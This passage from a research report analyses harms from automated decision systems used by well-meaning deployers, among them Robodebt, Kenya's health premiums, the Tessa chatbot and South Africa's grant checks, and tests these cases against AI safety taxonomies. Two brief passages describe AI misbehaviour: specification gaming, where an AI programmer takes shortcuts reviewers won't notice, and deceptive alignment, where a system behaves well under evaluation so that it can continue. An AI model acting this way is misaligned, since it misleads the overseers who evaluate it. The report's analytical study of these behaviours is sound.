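| Errors fall on people who can hardly contest them | Hospital, Kenya, Robodebt | Lebanon, Wisconsin, Tessa |
| A budget fixes the cut-off | Hospital, Lebanon | England, where policy limited the top grades |
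| Someone changes the system or uses it beyond its test setting | Tessa, Robodebt, Amsterdam | Kenya |
| An accurate prediction comes with no help | Wisconsin | Penda, before the coaching |

These causes need different remedies. A developer can retrain the hospital score to predict illness instead of cost. But in Lebanon, at most a fifth of the families who lost their parcels would probably have kept them under a better formula, because the budget excluded the rest. Wisconsin's scores already ranked students well, so more accurate scores would have achieved little without tutors or money.

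A proxy does the most damage when it is wrong about the same people every time. Suppose a formula wrongly excludes a fifth of poor families at each annual review. If the errors are random, fewer than one poor family in 100 is excluded three years in a row, but if they depend on something lasting, such as a solid house inherited from a parent, 20 in 100 are. Kenya's formula and England's grading model both made lasting errors, because they rated unusual people as closer to an average than they were.

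Errors last longer when a decision is hard to contest. England's grading model and Robodebt both replaced facts about a person with an average and affected hundreds of thousands of people. The pupils got their teachers' grades back within days, while many welfare claimants paid debts they did not owe because they had no payslips from years before.

### What a shortage does at each stage

Most of the deployers adopted these systems because they were short of staff time (Lebanon), income records (Kenya) or exam results (England).

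Money only partly explains how well deployers tested their systems. NEDA could have found Tessa's fault by asking it a few dozen questions about dieting. Kenya's insurance authority and Australia's welfare department already had evidence of serious errors before they launched their systems. Money mattered more at Penda, where outside funders paid for a trial that few clinic chains could afford.

Appeals are especially likely to suffer when resources are short, because a deployer pays for every appeal it hears but usually pays nothing for an error that nobody reports. Kenya's authority automated its appeal line, Robodebt's designers left a phone number off their letters, and WFP ran its 2026 refugee selection without appeals.

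How willing deployers are to stop using a system depends partly on what they would lose. Restoring England's grades cost the government almost nothing directly, but Robodebt's savings were already in the budget, and Kenya's authority needs the premiums it collects.

Some of the harm had little to do with scarcity. The hospital score's developer could have predicted illness from the data it already had. Tessa's supplier added a feature without making sure the charity understood it. Wisconsin's education department knew about the racial gap in false alarms for about two years, and telling schools would have cost very little. Penda faced a severe shortage too, yet its tool reduced errors in clinicians' notes and may have improved care.

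### What ended the harm

Public protest was the fastest remedy, but it worked only in England, where pupils across the country received their grades on the same morning and could see at once that something was wrong. Robodebt's errors reached people in private letters over several years, and each recipient could easily assume the mistake was their own. Patients with a low hospital score may never have known they had been scored.

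Journalists took longer. The reporters who audited Kenya's formula published nine months after first asking for its details, and the premiums were still in place six months after that. Wisconsin withdrew its scores six months after a press report but did not say the report was the reason.

Courts were even slower, and Kenya's judges have repeatedly criticised the insurance scheme without stopping it. But litigation against Robodebt won refunds and compensation, which auditors and journalists had no power to order.

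Amsterdam's pilot exposed far fewer people to the fault than full use would have. The trials in Lebanon and at Penda had a different purpose, which was to measure how a system affected people. Such measurements can improve the next decision but do not undo harm already done.

### Automation bias and the human in the loop

Many deployers keep a "human in the loop", a person who can check or overrule the system. This safeguard can fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the software gave no warning.

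According to Government Communications, people need enough time, relevant expertise, and the authority or psychological safety to challenge an output. They also need to be right when they do. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

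Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 percent of the wrong outputs and spoils 3 percent of the correct ones. If the system is wrong 30 percent of the time, review cuts the error rate to about 14 percent. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, review cuts it only to 4.9 percent. As the system improves, a reviewer who was once valuable may therefore add almost nothing.

Real reviewers may do much worse than this. The figures from the Nigerian study imply that the community health workers followed about 36 percent of the language model's useful recommendations and 30 percent of the others, only slightly better than choosing at random.

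At Penda, coaching halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. This was probably an improvement, because experts judged most of the alerts appropriate. But a clinician who learns to agree with a usually reliable tool may become less likely to notice its rare mistakes.

People were most useful when they could get information the software did not have. Before Robodebt, Australian officers contacted claimants and could ask employers about individual payments. Penda's clinicians could examine the patient. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary has much less information to work with.

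A check can also become a formality when the reviewer has too many cases. In 2024 a complainant alleged that a senior employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes the resulting investigation. A reviewer who approves 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, whether a colleague or a computer prepared them.

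The nine cases suggest that harm lasts longest when an error saves the deployer money and the person harmed cannot easily prove the error. This pattern can be tested against three other cases that were not used to form it.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults of working age with little or no income. It now pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to roughly 8 million people. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. Software checks their details against government databases and their bank accounts, and a positive result can disqualify them without anyone checking what it means.

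In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) describes how these checks fail. The bank check counts all money entering an account in a month as income and excludes anyone who receives more than 624 rand. If a woman with no income receives 700 rand from her brother to buy medicine for their mother, she loses that month's grant. The databases are often out of date, so people can still be listed as students or employees after they have stopped studying or working. Both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable.

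The applicants put the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion at 33 percent and the failure rate of appeals at 99 percent, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). These figures come from one side of the case, but a very high failure rate would be unsurprising because the regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so the tribunal would usually see the same faulty record. The state conceded that the appeals process was too narrow.

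The number of successful applicants fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the new regulations took effect. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes this fall to the digital application process. The software's checks probably explain little of it, because applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and the share approved stayed at 69 percent. People may have stopped applying because they had to apply online, or because the government had lowered the income limit. The checks may have mattered more later, since the share approved had dropped to 59 percent by March 2023 even though the income limit had risen again.

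South Africa's government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible. Paying all of them 370 rand a month would cost about 81 billion rand a year, compared with a 2024–25 budget of 33.6 billion. In Lebanon, WFP matched the cut-off to the number of places, whereas South Africa's regulations set an income limit for eligibility and capped total payments at the year's budget. Spending never reached the cap, and Twala attributed this to the barriers that kept eligible people out. He concluded that the government meant the checks to reduce the number of recipients, and declared the checks and the cap unconstitutional.

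The state denies this and says the checks prevent fraud and waste. At the appeal hearing, its lawyers estimated that expanding the grant would cost 93 to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). They also argued that processing about 15 million people by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". Their claim is plausible, because ten minutes per person each month would take more than 15,000 full-time staff. The objection has force against the order to abolish the automated checks, but very little against letting people apply in person or submit new evidence on appeal.

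The case fits the pattern closely because the errors saved money, fell on people with few means of contesting them, and lasted. The applicants went to court in July 2023 and won in January 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal in August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). If the court upholds Twala's finding about the purpose of the checks, the government will look less like a well-intentioned deployer and more like the government behind Robodebt.

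The five causes do not cover everything that went wrong. An outdated employment record differs from a badly chosen proxy because it would give the right answer if updated. Between 10 and 15 percent of approved applicants also went unpaid each month, which the eligibility checks cannot explain.

### American veterans' claims

The VA paid more than $195 billion in compensation to 6.9 million veterans and family members in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the US Government Accountability Office. The VA uses software to collect evidence for disability claims, but staff make the decisions. For some survivors' claims, software can do everything from reading the application to authorising the payment.

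The department has good reason to automate evidence collection. A former VA official told The War Horse that gathering and interpreting information took up about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending. VA officials say automation has also improved accuracy, and the department processed a record 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

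Employees give a less favourable account in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation published in November. They say an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to denials. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026), published in August, found that the number of veterans waiting for a second review had doubled since President Trump took office. One veteran, Paul Rushing, received a denial letter that cited a medical opinion his doctor had never given and illnesses he did not have. He blames text copied from another veteran's letter.

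It is hard to tell how much of this harm comes from the software. More decisions lead to more requests for review, and a rushed employee can paste the wrong paragraph even without automation. The haste fits the pattern, but these reports do not separate its effects from those of automation.

The evidence is clearer for an earlier tool that summarised blood-pressure readings for disability claims. Fox News reports that staff made the final decisions, but incomplete data in the summaries led to several wrong ones. A reviewer cannot easily notice a reading that is missing from a summary. U.S. Medicine reports that a VA official recently assured Congress that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", but this was also true of the claims that were decided wrongly.

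The survivors' claims fit the pattern much less well. The software can grant a claim but not deny one, and it passes the rest to staff, so its payment errors mostly cost the department money. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined the equivalent of a year's automated decisions, about 8,100. Nearly all had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence, but most of the grants were justified. At least 2 percent led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million, or about $17,000 each. Task & Purpose reported one case in which the system approved $22,692 within two days for a family that was not entitled to it.

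An error may persist even when it saves no money, simply because nobody with the power to correct it is looking for it. The VA's errors did not save it money, but after its inspectors shared their preliminary findings in March 2025, they still found similar errors in decisions from that September and October. One possible reason is that $2.7 million is easy to overlook in a budget of this size. Another is that the checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data and followed its rules correctly, which can miss a fault in the rules themselves.

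Software that can approve but not refuse could protect people elsewhere. Australia's welfare department, for example, could have used averaged income to close cases while leaving an officer to decide on any possible debt. The approach is less useful where places are limited, as in Lebanon, because a family that wrongly gets a place takes it from another. It also works only if staff have time to review the cases the software passes on.

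### American food assistance

About 36 million Americans get help buying groceries through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The federal government has historically paid for all the benefits, while states decide who qualifies. Under a new law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or higher will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits. Based on 2025 figures, this could apply to 35 states, according to a Brookings analysis that Blake cites in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

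Several states have turned to AI to lower their error rates. Michigan's system checks cases before approval and found $150,000 in potential errors in 17,500 reviews, or less than $9 per review. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that ranks cases by risk. The supplier says the software helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. West Virginia has bought the same software, and Florida has set aside $4 million for a similar purpose.

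The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments to people who receive benefits, but it leaves out cases where the state wrongly turns away eligible people, which the federal government measures separately. The rate is therefore an imperfect proxy for the program's goal, even if a state's software works perfectly.

Suppose a state has 1,000 households with equal benefits. The 200 with irregular earnings have a payment error rate of 20 percent, because their income keeps changing. The other 800 have an error rate of 4 percent. The overall error rate is (200 × 20% + 800 × 4%) ÷ 1,000, or 7.2 percent. If extra checks drive away half of the households with irregular earnings, the rate falls to (100 × 20% + 800 × 4%) ÷ 900, or 5.8 percent. The state is now below the threshold, although it has corrected no payments and 100 households have lost their benefits. If it distributes $1 billion a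 year in benefits, it avoids a bill of at least $50 million.

There is no evidence that a state has done this deliberately, or that the new tools have caused such losses. Nevada says its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. Catching an underpayment early would help a family, and fewer mistakes could also mean fewer demands for repayment. The case therefore fits the pattern's conditions but does not yet show the predicted harm.

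Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions. This protects families if a caseworker can phone them and has time to do so. But ignoring a correct warning may add to the state's bill, while accepting a false one may not show up in the main error rate. Michigan has not published how often its tool flags a case wrongly. An earlier Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of that system's fraud findings, it found that 93 percent did not involve fraud.

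A family may also struggle to correct a mistake that the state has no financial reason to find. In 2025 an error in Michigan's benefits system led the state to deny Marie Noon Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, although she was eligible. Noon is a former bank manager who is comfortable with technology, but *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that she took months to get the decision reversed and nearly gave up several times.

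## Where AI safety frameworks place these cases

Researchers sort AI risks into types so they can match each type with a remedy and with people to carry it out. If a harm such as Kenya's insurance premiums fits none of the types, AI safety work can easily miss it. Several published schemes do cover such harms, but they put them in different categories, and some then leave that category out of their scope.

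### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues group risks by which actor, if any, intends harm, because the remedies differ. In *misuse* the user intends harm, and in *misalignment* the AI system does. The other two areas, mistakes and structural risks, have no adversary. A *mistake* is "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" from a system that did not know they would. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* arise from many people, organisations or systems together, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

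Shah and colleagues classify a harm as misalignment only if the system acts knowingly, but they treat it as knowing if the harm has an *intrinsic reason*, meaning a cause inside the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. Flawed training data is enough, so they list biased decision-support systems, such as ones that reject too many loan applications from minority groups, as examples of misalignment. The American hospital's score could also count, since its bias came from a decision to train it on cost, but only if the developer wanted to find sick patients. If the developer only wanted to forecast spending, the software did what the developer intended and was not misaligned.

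Tessa's diet advice looks more like a mistake. A mistake has an *extrinsic reason*, which depends on circumstances the system had no information about. Shah and colleagues give the example of a joke about death told to someone who turns out to be at a funeral. Similarly, a calorie limit that suits many adults can harm a reader who has an eating disorder. But Sharon Maxwell had mentioned eating disorders in her first question, so the software had that information and failed to use it.

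Robodebt is harder to classify. The Australian department both designed and ran the scheme, so no user was defying a developer. A minister or department head could have stopped it, so it was not structural in the strict sense. Each false debt could count as a separate mistake, but the definition of a mistake assumes a period too short for the surrounding circumstances to change, and Robodebt ran for more than four years while warnings accumulated. Shah and colleagues expect such gaps and say their four areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

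The paper then sets mistakes and structural risks aside, for three reasons. It covers only harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", because society cannot wait to observe such harm before preparing for it. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply.

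The first reason is a fair way to limit a paper about future systems. The second is a poor guide to what happens in a welfare office, though Shah and colleagues do not offer it as one. They recommend releasing systems in stages, which is how Amsterdam found the fault in its model. Australia's department also ran a pilot but went ahead anyway, and the eating-disorder charity NEDA saw no reason to keep testing a chatbot whose replies it believed could not change. Safety engineering protects people only where the deployer practises it and acts on the results. The third reason holds for Lebanon, where no developer could have enlarged the World Food Programme's budget, but not for the hospital score, whose developer could have predicted illness from data it already had.

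### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents (harm from systems that behave in unintended ways). Both labels focus on the last step before the harm, when somebody abuses a system or the system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives behind that step. One of its questions is whether circumstances push even "well-intentioned and competent" decision-makers into risky choices.

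They illustrate this with a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its rivals. The engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

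This describes resource pressure better than any of DeepMind's four areas, but imperfectly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly discuss competition between companies or states, whereas WFP and Kenya's health ministry were not competing with anyone. They also mention accidental algorithmic bias as something a single company or country can deal with, so they would probably have classed the hospital score as an accident. They assume that a structural risk would stay much the same if any one agent behaved differently. That excludes most of the nine cases, in which a single organisation could have prevented or ended the harm. Lebanon is the clearest exception, because thousands of families would have lost their food whatever WFP's analysts had done.

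*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) goes further and argues that the older labels, "accident" and "misuse", are misleading. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) "Accident" suggests nobody could have seen the harm coming, and "misuse" suggests somebody wanted it. Krueger expects something in between, in which people who should know better deploy AI recklessly because they gain from it, and adds that good intentions are no excuse. The essay is about extinction, but the description also fits Kenya's launch, which came days after a written warning, and Robodebt, which went ahead despite early evidence of errors.

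Several replies to Krueger defend the word "accident". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out that industrial accidents usually involve an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah, who is listed first on the later DeepMind paper, thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to excuse people, since the public readily blames Boeing for the accidents of its 737 MAX aircraft. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would conclude developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them the other way. Robodebt supports both Shah and Krueger, because particular officials misled their overseers, and they did so after ministers had already counted the savings.

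### Sorting by responsibility and intent

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy by Critch and Russell, sorts AI risks into six types according to whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The first type is diffusion of responsibility, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares. The next three cover technologies whose effects are bigger than expected, those whose effects are worse than expected, and those whose makers are indifferent to the harm. The last two are the use of AI as a weapon by criminals and by states.

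The "Worse than expected" category comes very close to describing harm by well-intentioned deployers, since it covers "large, well-intentioned interventions that go wrong". In one invented story illustrating it, an email assistant learns from how often people send its suggested messages. People rely on it more when it makes them nervous about the other person, so it gradually leads much of the population to distrust one another. The story's developers had treated use as a sign of benefit, much as the hospital's developer treated cost as a sign of need. England's grading model also fits this category.

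Tessa's case is more like a story about effects that are bigger than expected. In that story, an advice chatbot does well in a six-month test. Groups of friends, which the test had not included, then adopt it and encourage one another to leave their jobs. Tessa was also used by people its trial had not covered, although its reach was much smaller.

Robodebt fits the category of "willful indifference", in which employees notice the harm but cannot easily change anything because the organisation profits from its current strategy and faces no outside pressure. The category is useful for deployers whose intentions are disputed, because a project can move into it. Kenya's premiums look like an intervention that went worse than expected, but they look more like indifference the longer the health ministry leaves them uncorrected after the audit.

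The taxonomy has two limits for cases like these. It covers "societal-scale" harms, which include harms to individuals only when enough people suffer them. Robodebt probably qualifies because it pursued 433,000 people, but too few people read Tessa's diet tips for that case to count. Every type except diffusion of responsibility also depends on what the technology's creators intended. The hospital bought its score and NEDA received its chatbot from a supplier, so neither deployer's aims or decisions affect how its case is classified.

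### A narrower scope and a wider one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers only general-purpose AI, models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Seven of the nine cases used formulas or small predictive models, so they fall outside its scope however much harm they did. Penda Health's tool and the later version of Tessa could count as reliability problems, which the report classes as malfunctions. But Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as cases where systems "fail or operate outside intended parameters", and a model can also do harm while working normally in the wrong setting. The chapters on systemic risks deal with jobs and human autonomy.

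After consultation, the 2026 edition was limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves the broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, started instead from harms that had already happened. She studied more than 200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Three of the six mechanisms she identified are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional:

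- An *AI failure* is an error, a malfunction or biased output. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allocated hours of home care to disabled people miscalculated them for more than 19 percent of recipients. Neither the state agency nor its supplier found the error until a lawsuit made them look.
- A *failure of human oversight* occurs when people do not catch the system's errors. Voice-recognition software flagged 97 percent of recordings from an English test for immigrants to Britain as possible cheating. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result.
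- *Integration harm* comes from a system that works as intended in a setting it does not suit. In Chicago, software that detects gunshots led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called for help.

The hospital score is a good example of integration harm, because it forecast costs accurately and did harm only when the hospital used the forecasts to choose patients. Wisconsin's warnings would resemble the Chicago case if they took up counsellors' time without helping students, but nobody has measured whether they did.

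In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. The mechanisms do not record what a deployer was trying to achieve, so this count does not show how many of the deployers meant well. The database also depends on press reports, so it probably underrepresents integration harm, which is rarely dramatic. Hoffmann acknowledges that many cases fall between intentional and innocent, and she treats doubtful ones as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. Under this rule, Robodebt would probably have counted as unintentional until investigators obtained the government's internal documents.

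*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) lists "inappropriate deployments" separately from intentional and unintentional harms. The paper reports on a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University organised for more than 45 AI specialists. This category covers immature systems and cases where people misunderstand how a model behaves, often because nobody examined its limits closely enough. It fits Tessa better than the other labels do, since NEDA believed that its chatbot could not compose its own answers.

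The table shows where five of the cases seem to belong in the three most detailed schemes.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | *TASRA* | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital | Misalignment, if the developer wanted to find sick patients | Worse than expected | Integration harm or AI failure |
| WFP in Lebanon | Structural for most families, a mistake for some | Worse than expected, for the wrongly dropped families | AI failure, for the wrongly dropped families |
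| Kenya's premiums | Misalignment, unless the designers accepted the errors | Worse than expected, possibly indifference | AI failure |
| Tessa | Mistake | Bigger or worse than expected | AI failure |
| Robodebt | No clear place | Indifference | Integration harm, close to harm by design |

### Would the usual remedies have worked?

A label is useful only if the remedy attached to it would have helped. AI safety work offers three broad remedies: making a model do what people ask, keeping malicious people from using it, and making it more capable so that it errs less. The next table shows whether each would have prevented the harm in four of the cases.

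| Case | A model that did exactly what the deployer asked | Blocking malicious users | A more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital | No, if the request was to predict cost. Largely, if it was to find the sickest patients | No | No, if it still predicted cost |
| WFP in Lebanon | For at most about a fifth of the dropped families | No | For at most about a fifth |
| Kenya's premiums | Only if the request was for true incomes | No | Partly, if it had better information |
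| Tessa | Yes for the diet advice, no for the helpline's closure | No | Probably for much of the diet advice |

Blocking malicious users would have prevented none of these harms. The nearest thing to a malicious user in Kenya is an applicant who hides a phone or a radio to get a lower premium. Catching these applicants would raise premiums for some wealthier households, but also for poor families whose incomes the formula already overestimates.

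Greater capability helps less than one might expect, because some of the errors come from missing information. Let x be a household's answers to the questionnaire, y its income (on whatever scale the formula uses), and f(x) the model's prediction. The best possible prediction, m(x), is the average income of all households that give the same answers. The average squared error then has two parts:

average of (y − f(x))² = average of (y − m(x))² + average of (f(x) − m(x))²

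A better model can reduce only the second part, because the first comes from differences between households that look identical on the form. Suppose two families give the same answers, but one earns 11,000 shillings a month and the other 26,000. Any model must give both the same estimate. If the estimate is 18,500, both owe about 509 shillings a month, although the correct premiums would be 303 and 715.

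A very capable system could, however, collect more information as well as make better use of what it has. A current language model could probably conduct the long spending interviews that were impractical for WFP's staff, by phone and at a much lower cost. Families would still have a reason to understate what they spend, and in Lebanon even perfect answers would not have increased the budget for parcels.

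In the hospital and Kenya cases, the value of an obedient model depends on what the deployer asked for. The hospital wanted to help sick patients and Kenya wanted to charge people what they could afford, but each relied on a formula with a narrower target. Alignment researchers have closely studied this gap between purpose and target.

### The proxy as a specification problem

Shah and colleagues use the term *specification gaming* for cases in which the reward or training data gives a system incentives its designers would not want, and they describe it as very common. In one of their examples, a developer rewards an AI programmer for the number of code changes that go into use. The system learns to get its changes approved rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice.

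The general form is simple. Someone wants an outcome U but can measure only R, so they build a system that chooses whatever scores highest on R:

a* = the action a that maximises R(a)

If R and U usually rise together, a* will often be a good choice. When they diverge, the system still optimizes for R. At the hospital, U was care for the patients who needed it most and R was predicted cost, so a more accurate cost forecast would not have removed the difference between them.

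This argument also applies to systems that aren't machines. In the invented example about American food assistance, the state gamed its specification without AI when it lowered its payment error rate by driving away households with irregular earnings. Robodebt has a rough counterpart to *deceptive alignment*, the failure Shah and colleagues fear most, in which an AI system with the wrong goal behaves well under evaluation so that it can continue. When the Ombudsman asked about the scheme's legality, officials gave a false explanation, and the scheme continued.

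Some remedies also apply to these cases. *TASRA* describes *assistance games*, in which an AI system is uncertain about what a person wants and learns it from the person's behaviour. A tool built on this principle might have asked the hospital whether it was looking for its costliest patients or its sickest, and that question alone could have exposed the fault. Proxies contributed to the harm in most of the nine cases, so deployers can learn a good deal from research on specifying goals.

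### Where the likeness ends

Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the model, which an overseer can in principle detect by examining the model alone. At the hospital, an overseer would also have had to know what the score was used for. It would have been harmless for planning next year's budget, and was a problem only because the hospital used it to decide who got extra care.

Alignment also measures a system against the intentions of the people who build or use it, and the people it affects may want something else. An economist who worked on the Kenyan government's formula said the government put classifying the rich correctly ahead of classifying the poor correctly. A model that carried out this choice would be aligned with the government and would still overcharge poor families. *TASRA* comes closer to the problem because it includes the rest of society as a party alongside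 the system, its creators and its users. But including the affected people does not settle what the system should do. Each family in Lebanon wanted the parcels, and even a system that understood their preferences could not have given all of them what they wanted.

The most important difference is who wants the error corrected. A developer whose model games its reward is usually worse off, and can change the reward and retrain the model. An institution may benefit from its own bad proxy, as Australia's government expected to benefit from Robodebt when it budgeted for the savings. The courts, auditors and parliaments that oversee an institution can order it to stop or to pay compensation, but they first have to learn what it is doing, often from the institution itself.

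### Three versions of the neglect claim

The criticism that AI safety frameworks overlook well-intentioned deployers is mostly wrong if it means that the frameworks have no category for them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about pressure on well-intentioned decision-makers in 2019, and the category "worse than expected" describes the harms these deployers cause almost exactly. But none of the frameworks has a heading for an organisation that harms people because it is short of money or staff, and those that classify harms by the developer's intentions leave little room for the deployer's choices.

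A second version of the neglect claim is that the frameworks have a category for these cases but set it aside. This is true of two prominent ones, the DeepMind paper and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which both do so openly. Setting these harms aside is a reasonable division of labour if other people are working on them. The claim is not true of Hoffmann or of François and colleagues, who treat faulty deployment as a central concern.

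The third version, that the remedies do not reach the deployer, has the best support. Shah and colleagues propose better training, monitoring and access controls, nearly all of which the developer controls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these documents describe how a company will manage the risks of its own models, so they do not apply to a ministry that fits a regression to survey data. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look beyond developers to regulation and legal liability, but they warn that regulators themselves often lack resources and expertise.

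Hoffmann is the main exception. She recommends that deployers assess a system's likely effects before adopting it, consult the people it will affect, and let them appeal to a human. These measures address much of what went wrong in Kenya and Australia. But an assessment protects people only if somebody is willing to act on it or can force the deployer to. Kenya's insurance authority had a consultant's written assessment before it launched the premiums, and Australia's government had advice from its own lawyers.

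This gap may narrow as the technology changes. Hoffmann found that harm so far has had little to do with a model's capability, so rules that apply only to the most powerful models would miss most of it. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* adds that the pattern may change as general-purpose models spread through public administration. If a welfare office ran its checks on a hosted model, the developer could set terms of use, monitor requests and train the model to point out a doubtful proxy. Shah and colleagues already recommend monitoring and access restrictions, but as defences against people who mean harm.

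## Who works on these harms, and whether they are neglected

Most remedies that AI safety researchers propose are for developers to carry out. This focus matters more if, as critics of the field say, too few other people are helping hospitals, aid agencies and welfare offices use AI safely.

### The charge

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon, while deployment risks come from how an institution uses the system on people. Orembo, who serves on a committee developing Kenya's AI policy, gives the examples of a credit score that shuts out informal workers, a welfare system that offers no appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. A system can cause these harms even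 if it passes every test for model risks.

She also argues that safety proposals assume a safe background. A transparency report, for example, has consequences only where courts, data protection authorities and journalists can act on what it discloses.

The case of Kenya's insurance premiums partly supports her argument. The authority described its formula only after the Ombudsman ordered it to, and the audit that followed has not yet changed what people pay. But Kenya had an ombudsman, an active press and judges willing to rule against the government. Australia had all of these and more money, and Robodebt still lasted over four years, so working institutions are probably necessary but clearly not enough.

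Orembo's main remedy is a regional safety institute under the African Union, which could test imported systems in African languages and settings. Such testing would suit a translation tool or the language models planned for 1,000 African clinics. It would have done less about the premiums, because they come from a regression on Kenya's own household survey.

In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) makes a similar case about Europe and proposes examining four things in any deployment: the institution's incentives, its capacity to manage the system, whether people can hold it to account, and whether anyone keeps monitoring the system after launch. Robodebt would have failed on incentives, because its savings were already in the budget, and Tessa would have failed on monitoring.

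A school district that wants to buy an automated grading tool can easily find a vendor's brochure or a compliance checklist, but it will find much less help in first deciding whether the tool suits the school's purpose.

François and colleagues come close to the same view in one remark, that debate about open AI models concentrates on malicious builders and users and overlooks inappropriate deployments and "the actions of well-intentioned developers". The remark is about developers and one debate, so it is weaker support for a claim about deployers than it first appears. Their paper also leaves failures from premature deployment to later research. More usefully, they observe that safety discussions concentrate on the people who use a system and not on the people its decisions affect, and they list means-testing algorithms among the neglected examples.

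### What AI companies and universities publish

The best-known attempt to measure the gap is Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model put each of these into one of eight categories:

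- testing and evaluation
- alignment before deployment
- risks after deployment
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The companies worked mostly in the first two categories, while research on ethics and bias came overwhelmingly from universities. Even the testing papers were mostly about laboratory conditions. Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort those papers, and the models classed only about 15 to 35 percent as dealing substantively with systems in use.

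The study's separate keyword search for eight high-risk areas found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers fell into any of them. The table weights each paper by an institution's share of its authors.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
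| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

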